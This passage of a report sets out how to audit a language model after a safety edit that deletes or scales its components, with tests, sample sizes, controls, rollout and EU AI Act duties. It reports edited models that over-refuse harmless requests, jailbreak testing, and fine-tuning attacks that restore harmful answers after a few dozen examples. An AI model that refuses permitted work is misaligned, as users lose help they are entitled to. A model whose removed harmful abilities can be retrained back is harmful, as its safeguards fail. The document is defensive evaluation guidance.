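An audit should test whether the model has started refusing harmless requests or answering harmful ones. Si and colleagues reduced unsafe answers but doubled over-refusal, while Mushtaq and colleagues found that unlearning refusals in one subject weakened them in others. One set of prompts should contain harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python program, and another should contain harmful requests outside the target area. The model must stay within the margin on each set, and the developer shouldn't combine the scores, because opposite changes could cancel out.

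The "SARS-CoV-2" experiment showed that a word from the forget set can disrupt the answer to an unrelated question. To test for this, a developer can take questions with known answers and insert either a target term or a neutral term of similar length. Both models answer both versions:

extra loss = (edited model's score with neutral term − with target term) − (original model's score with neutral term − with target term)

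Suppose the original model scores 60% with neutral terms and 59% with target terms, while the edited model scores 59% and 48%. Target terms lower the original's score by 1 point and the edited model's by 11, so the extra loss is 10 points. Subtracting the original's drop matters because an odd word can lower even an undamaged model's score. The edited model passes if the upper confidence limit on the extra loss is below the margin.

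### Long reasoning and confidence

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, multiple-choice scores held up while competition maths scores collapsed. An audit should therefore include problems that require long written solutions, in maths, code or whatever else the model's users need. The main score should be accuracy on a single attempt. The developer should also count answers that loop or reach the length limit, since these became more common early in some pruned models.

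The sample size is the number of problems, so 16 attempts at each of 30 problems count as a sample of 30. For each problem, the developer subtracts the edited model's success rate from the original's, then averages the differences across problems. If the differences have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 300 problems give a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.3 points, which is narrow enough for a four-point margin. With 100 problems and fewer attempts at each, the interval might be ±6 points, which would reveal a large drop but not a modest one.

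A multiple-choice test is still worth running because it covers many subjects with little compute. It also provides the probabilities needed to check confidence calibration, which Tropeano and colleagues saw get worse while accuracy held steady. The developer fits a new temperature for each model on half of the questions, then compares expected calibration error and AUROC on the other half. Neither should get worse by more than about 0.03.

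There is no simple formula for the uncertainty in these measures, but a bootstrap can estimate it. A computer draws a new set of questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the models. After a few thousand draws, the range containing the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

### Relearning

Training Orgad and colleagues' pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers. A developer who plans to publish the model's weights or let customers fine-tune it should therefore train copies of it on a few examples of the target behaviour, on related material that doesn't include the test questions, and on ordinary harmless text. Fan and colleagues' results showed that using only one of these kinds of data isn't enough.

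The original model should get the same training, because fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards too. Both models should also learn a harmless new task, to check that the edited one hasn't simply become bad at learning.

The pass rule has to specify how much training an attacker can do. For example, it might require that after training on 100 examples, the edited model gives at most half as many harmful answers as the original. A model that fails may still be safe to offer through a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning, but the developer shouldn't claim to have removed the ability.

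### An open-ended comparison

All the tests above depend on someone guessing where damage might be. The last check looks for any difference between the model's answers to real users' prompts before and after the deletion. Kempf and colleagues' method, which uses a language model to describe the differences, suits this check. A person should also read every answer that went from right to wrong.

A problem that affects 0.3% of requests has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 prompts. With 200 prompts, a problem has to affect 1.5% of requests to have the same chance. Reading the outputs matters because a problem that appears only once is easy to miss.

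Searching through many possible changes produces false alarms. If nothing had changed, 67 tests at the 5% level would still flag about three behaviours. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged changes to 5%. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which:

p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / m

The k changes with the smallest p-values then count as confirmed. This check passes when the developer has fixed each confirmed change or has explained and accepted it.

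If a language model scores the answers, people should also score a sample of them, even when a second judge model agrees with the first. Ong and colleagues' two judge models agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but blind human ratings reproduced the main judge's ordering for only four of 15 headline behaviours.

For high-stakes uses, an internal comparison such as MNEME, from Kassem and colleagues, may be worth its cost.

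### Three controls

The unmodified model is the most important control. It should run with the same software, prompts and settings as the edited copy.

Deleting the same number of randomly chosen components from the same layers shows whether the choice of components mattered. Several random draws are better than one. If a random deletion reduces the target behaviour as much as the fix does, the developer's method for finding the right components hasn't worked. If it causes as much collateral damage, the fix is probably deleting too much. If it causes hardly any, the damage comes from the particular components the developer chose, and a better retain set may help. Ong and colleagues used random steering vectors as a similar control. These changed scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect, so the side effects they found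 weren't just a result of disturbing the model.

Scaling the components down may fix the problem well enough without deleting them. The developer can test them at 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their normal strength, then plot the target behaviour and the side effects. If most of the improvement appears by 50% and most of the damage appears below that, there is little reason to go to zero. But scaled weights still contain the original information, so anyone who has the model file and knows which weights were scaled could scale them back up.

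### A short list and a full list

A developer who needs to stop a serious problem today can't spend weeks on testing. A safety framework template from the evaluator METR (2025) separates lighter-touch from full evaluations, and the same split makes sense here. The short list is for a temporary, reversible fix on a company's own servers. The full list is for published weights, permanent fixes, and uses such as medicine where a wrong answer can seriously hurt someone.

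| Check | Short list | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Record and live check | Required | Required, and a second person rebuilds the model |
| Target behaviour | 300 new requests, plain and with one jailbreak | 300 new requests, plain, with four jailbreaks and with refusal disabled |
| Nearby harmless subjects | 160 prompts in each of 3 subjects, 5-point margin | 1,000 prompts in each of 10 subjects, 2-point margin |
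| Long reasoning | 100 problems, 4 attempts each, 10-point margin | 300 problems, 16 attempts each, 4-point margin |
| Multiple choice and calibration | 1,000 questions, 2-point margin for accuracy | 4,000 questions, 1-point margin for accuracy |
| Refusal in both directions | 300 prompts of each kind, 5-point margin | 1,000 prompts of each kind, 2-point margin |
| Target terms | The same 1,000 questions with inserted terms, 5-point margin | The same 4,000 questions with inserted terms, 2-point margin |
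| Relearning | Only if others can fine-tune the model | Three kinds of training data |
| Open-ended comparison | 200 real prompts | 1,000 real prompts and 500 more to confirm the findings |

These sizes assume that about 5% of answers change, so a developer should recalculate them after a small trial. For the short list, one random deletion and one scaled-down version are enough controls.

The short list can miss a lot. It would catch over-refusal like that of Orgad and colleagues' Llama if financial advice were one of the three subjects, but otherwise only the 200 real prompts might reveal it. If a fix has passed only the short list, the developer should therefore have a deadline, perhaps 30 days, to complete the full list or remove the fix.

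### Releasing the fix, reversing it and testing again

A company can reduce the risk further by releasing a reversible fix in stages. It can first run the edited model on copies of real requests without showing anyone the answers, then release the fix to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone.

Live results are harder to compare because the two groups of users ask different questions. Detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 4% with 80% power takes about 1,100 requests in each group. A service with 100,000 requests a day would collect that many from 1% of its traffic in just over a day. A smaller service needs to wait longer at each stage.

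The company should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as a one-point rise in refusals or a single dangerous medical answer. It also needs to keep the original model ready to run and plan for the target behaviour, which will return when the fix is removed. A filter on requests or answers could block that behaviour instead. The company cannot roll back weights that other people have already downloaded.

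A developer can also apply a reversible fix to only some requests. Siu and colleagues steered a model only when a prompt resembled the kind they wanted to change. For refusal, this greatly reduced the side effects without making the steering less effective. It worked less well for bias, because ordinary prompts were so similar to the targeted ones that they often triggered the steering too. Applying an ablation selectively could limit its damage in the same way, but the developer would have to test the trigger as well as the ablation.

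Any later change to the model can invalidate the audit. When Si and colleagues pruned an 8-bit copy of Mistral-7B, 3.83% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 1.17% for the pruned full-precision version. Over-refusal was slightly lower, at 41% compared with 46%. Results for one version therefore don't transfer exactly to another. The researchers quantized the model before pruning it, so this doesn't show what happens in the opposite order.

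After quantization, the developer should repeat the live check and all the behavioural tests. After fine-tuning, they should test the target behaviour first, because even harmless training can restore what a fix suppressed. After a change to the serving software or the system prompt, they should run at least the short list.

### The audit costs more than the fix

Si and colleagues took 455 seconds to prune Mistral-7B with a greedy method. An audit will take far longer, and a developer might reasonably ask whether it is worth doing for such a quick fix.

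The computing cost is moderate. The short list requires about 2,300 written answers from each version of the model, and the full list about 20,000. If answers to the long problems average 8,000 tokens and the others average 500, testing four versions (the original, the edited copy, a random deletion and a scaled-down copy) would take about 17 million tokens for the short list and 184 million for the full list. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the short list would cost roughly $170 and the full list $1,800. Judging the answers, fine-tuning the copies and paying people to write prompts and read answers would add to this, and staff time would probably be the largest expense.

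The developer can reuse the prompts and the original model's answers for every later fix to the same model. The developer can also run the quickest tests first and stop testing a version as soon as it fails. Siu and colleagues screened out settings with a KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions, and side effects often more than doubled without that screen.

Forecasting side effects might save more testing. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 answers to measure the side effects in each model directly, but only 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary answers to train a method that predicts them. For the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, the method was right about whether a behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which tests to run first, but not to replace them. The method also hasn't been tried on deletions.

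The effort of an audit should also be weighed against the harm a bad deletion could do to everyone who uses the model, not against the time the fix took. Deleting weights is quick whether or not it breaks the model. The objection is more convincing for a small team with few users. If such a team doesn't have the resources to test a deletion, it may do better with a safety instruction or a filter, which is easier to inspect and remove.

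### Whether EU law reaches a deletion

The EU's AI Act gives most of its duties for general-purpose models to the "provider", the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a company that deletes part of someone else's model can become the provider of the edited version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the large-scale risk that the most capable models pose.

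In the guidelines, a numerical indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, it can usually use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations instead. Deletion takes far less computation than this. Scoring the weights of an 8-billion-weight model on 824 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a millionth of that threshold, and it is unclear whether scoring counts as training.

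Practically every deletion would therefore fall below the threshold, which the guidelines call only "indicative". Under the wording of the underlying test, a deletion that disabled refusals in one of the most capable models could still qualify, because it could greatly increase the systemic risk. A narrow deletion that only stopped a model writing malware probably wouldn't. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room for this reading, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. It also states that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

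For most models, a modifier who becomes a provider would have fairly limited duties, which cover only the modification. The modifier would mainly have to document the changes and any new training data, and a pure deletion involves none. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier would also have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

Below the threshold, it is unclear who has to document the change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, infers that responsibility stays with the original provider unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. The original provider may not know about the deletion, so Orrick suggests contracts that require customers to report modifications and allow audits. An obvious item to include in those reports is the record of deleted components. Under newer guidance from the EU's AI Office, duties may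 shift depending on how much the model is modified and who controls the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

The rules are clearer when the original provider makes the deletion. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers models with systemic risk. Signatories must update their safety report if a model's capabilities or tendencies change materially. If the change was deliberate, they must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the new version, however little computation the change took. The code also requires safeguards to withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and it lists adequate sample sizes and statistical power as signs of a sound evaluation. An audit like this one could supply much of the evidence needed to meet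 these requirements.

Separate duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that these duties begin on 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then will generally be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A deletion that alters how the software ranks people could be such a change, so a company would need to compare rankings before and after the edit to tell whether it might bring the system under the rules.
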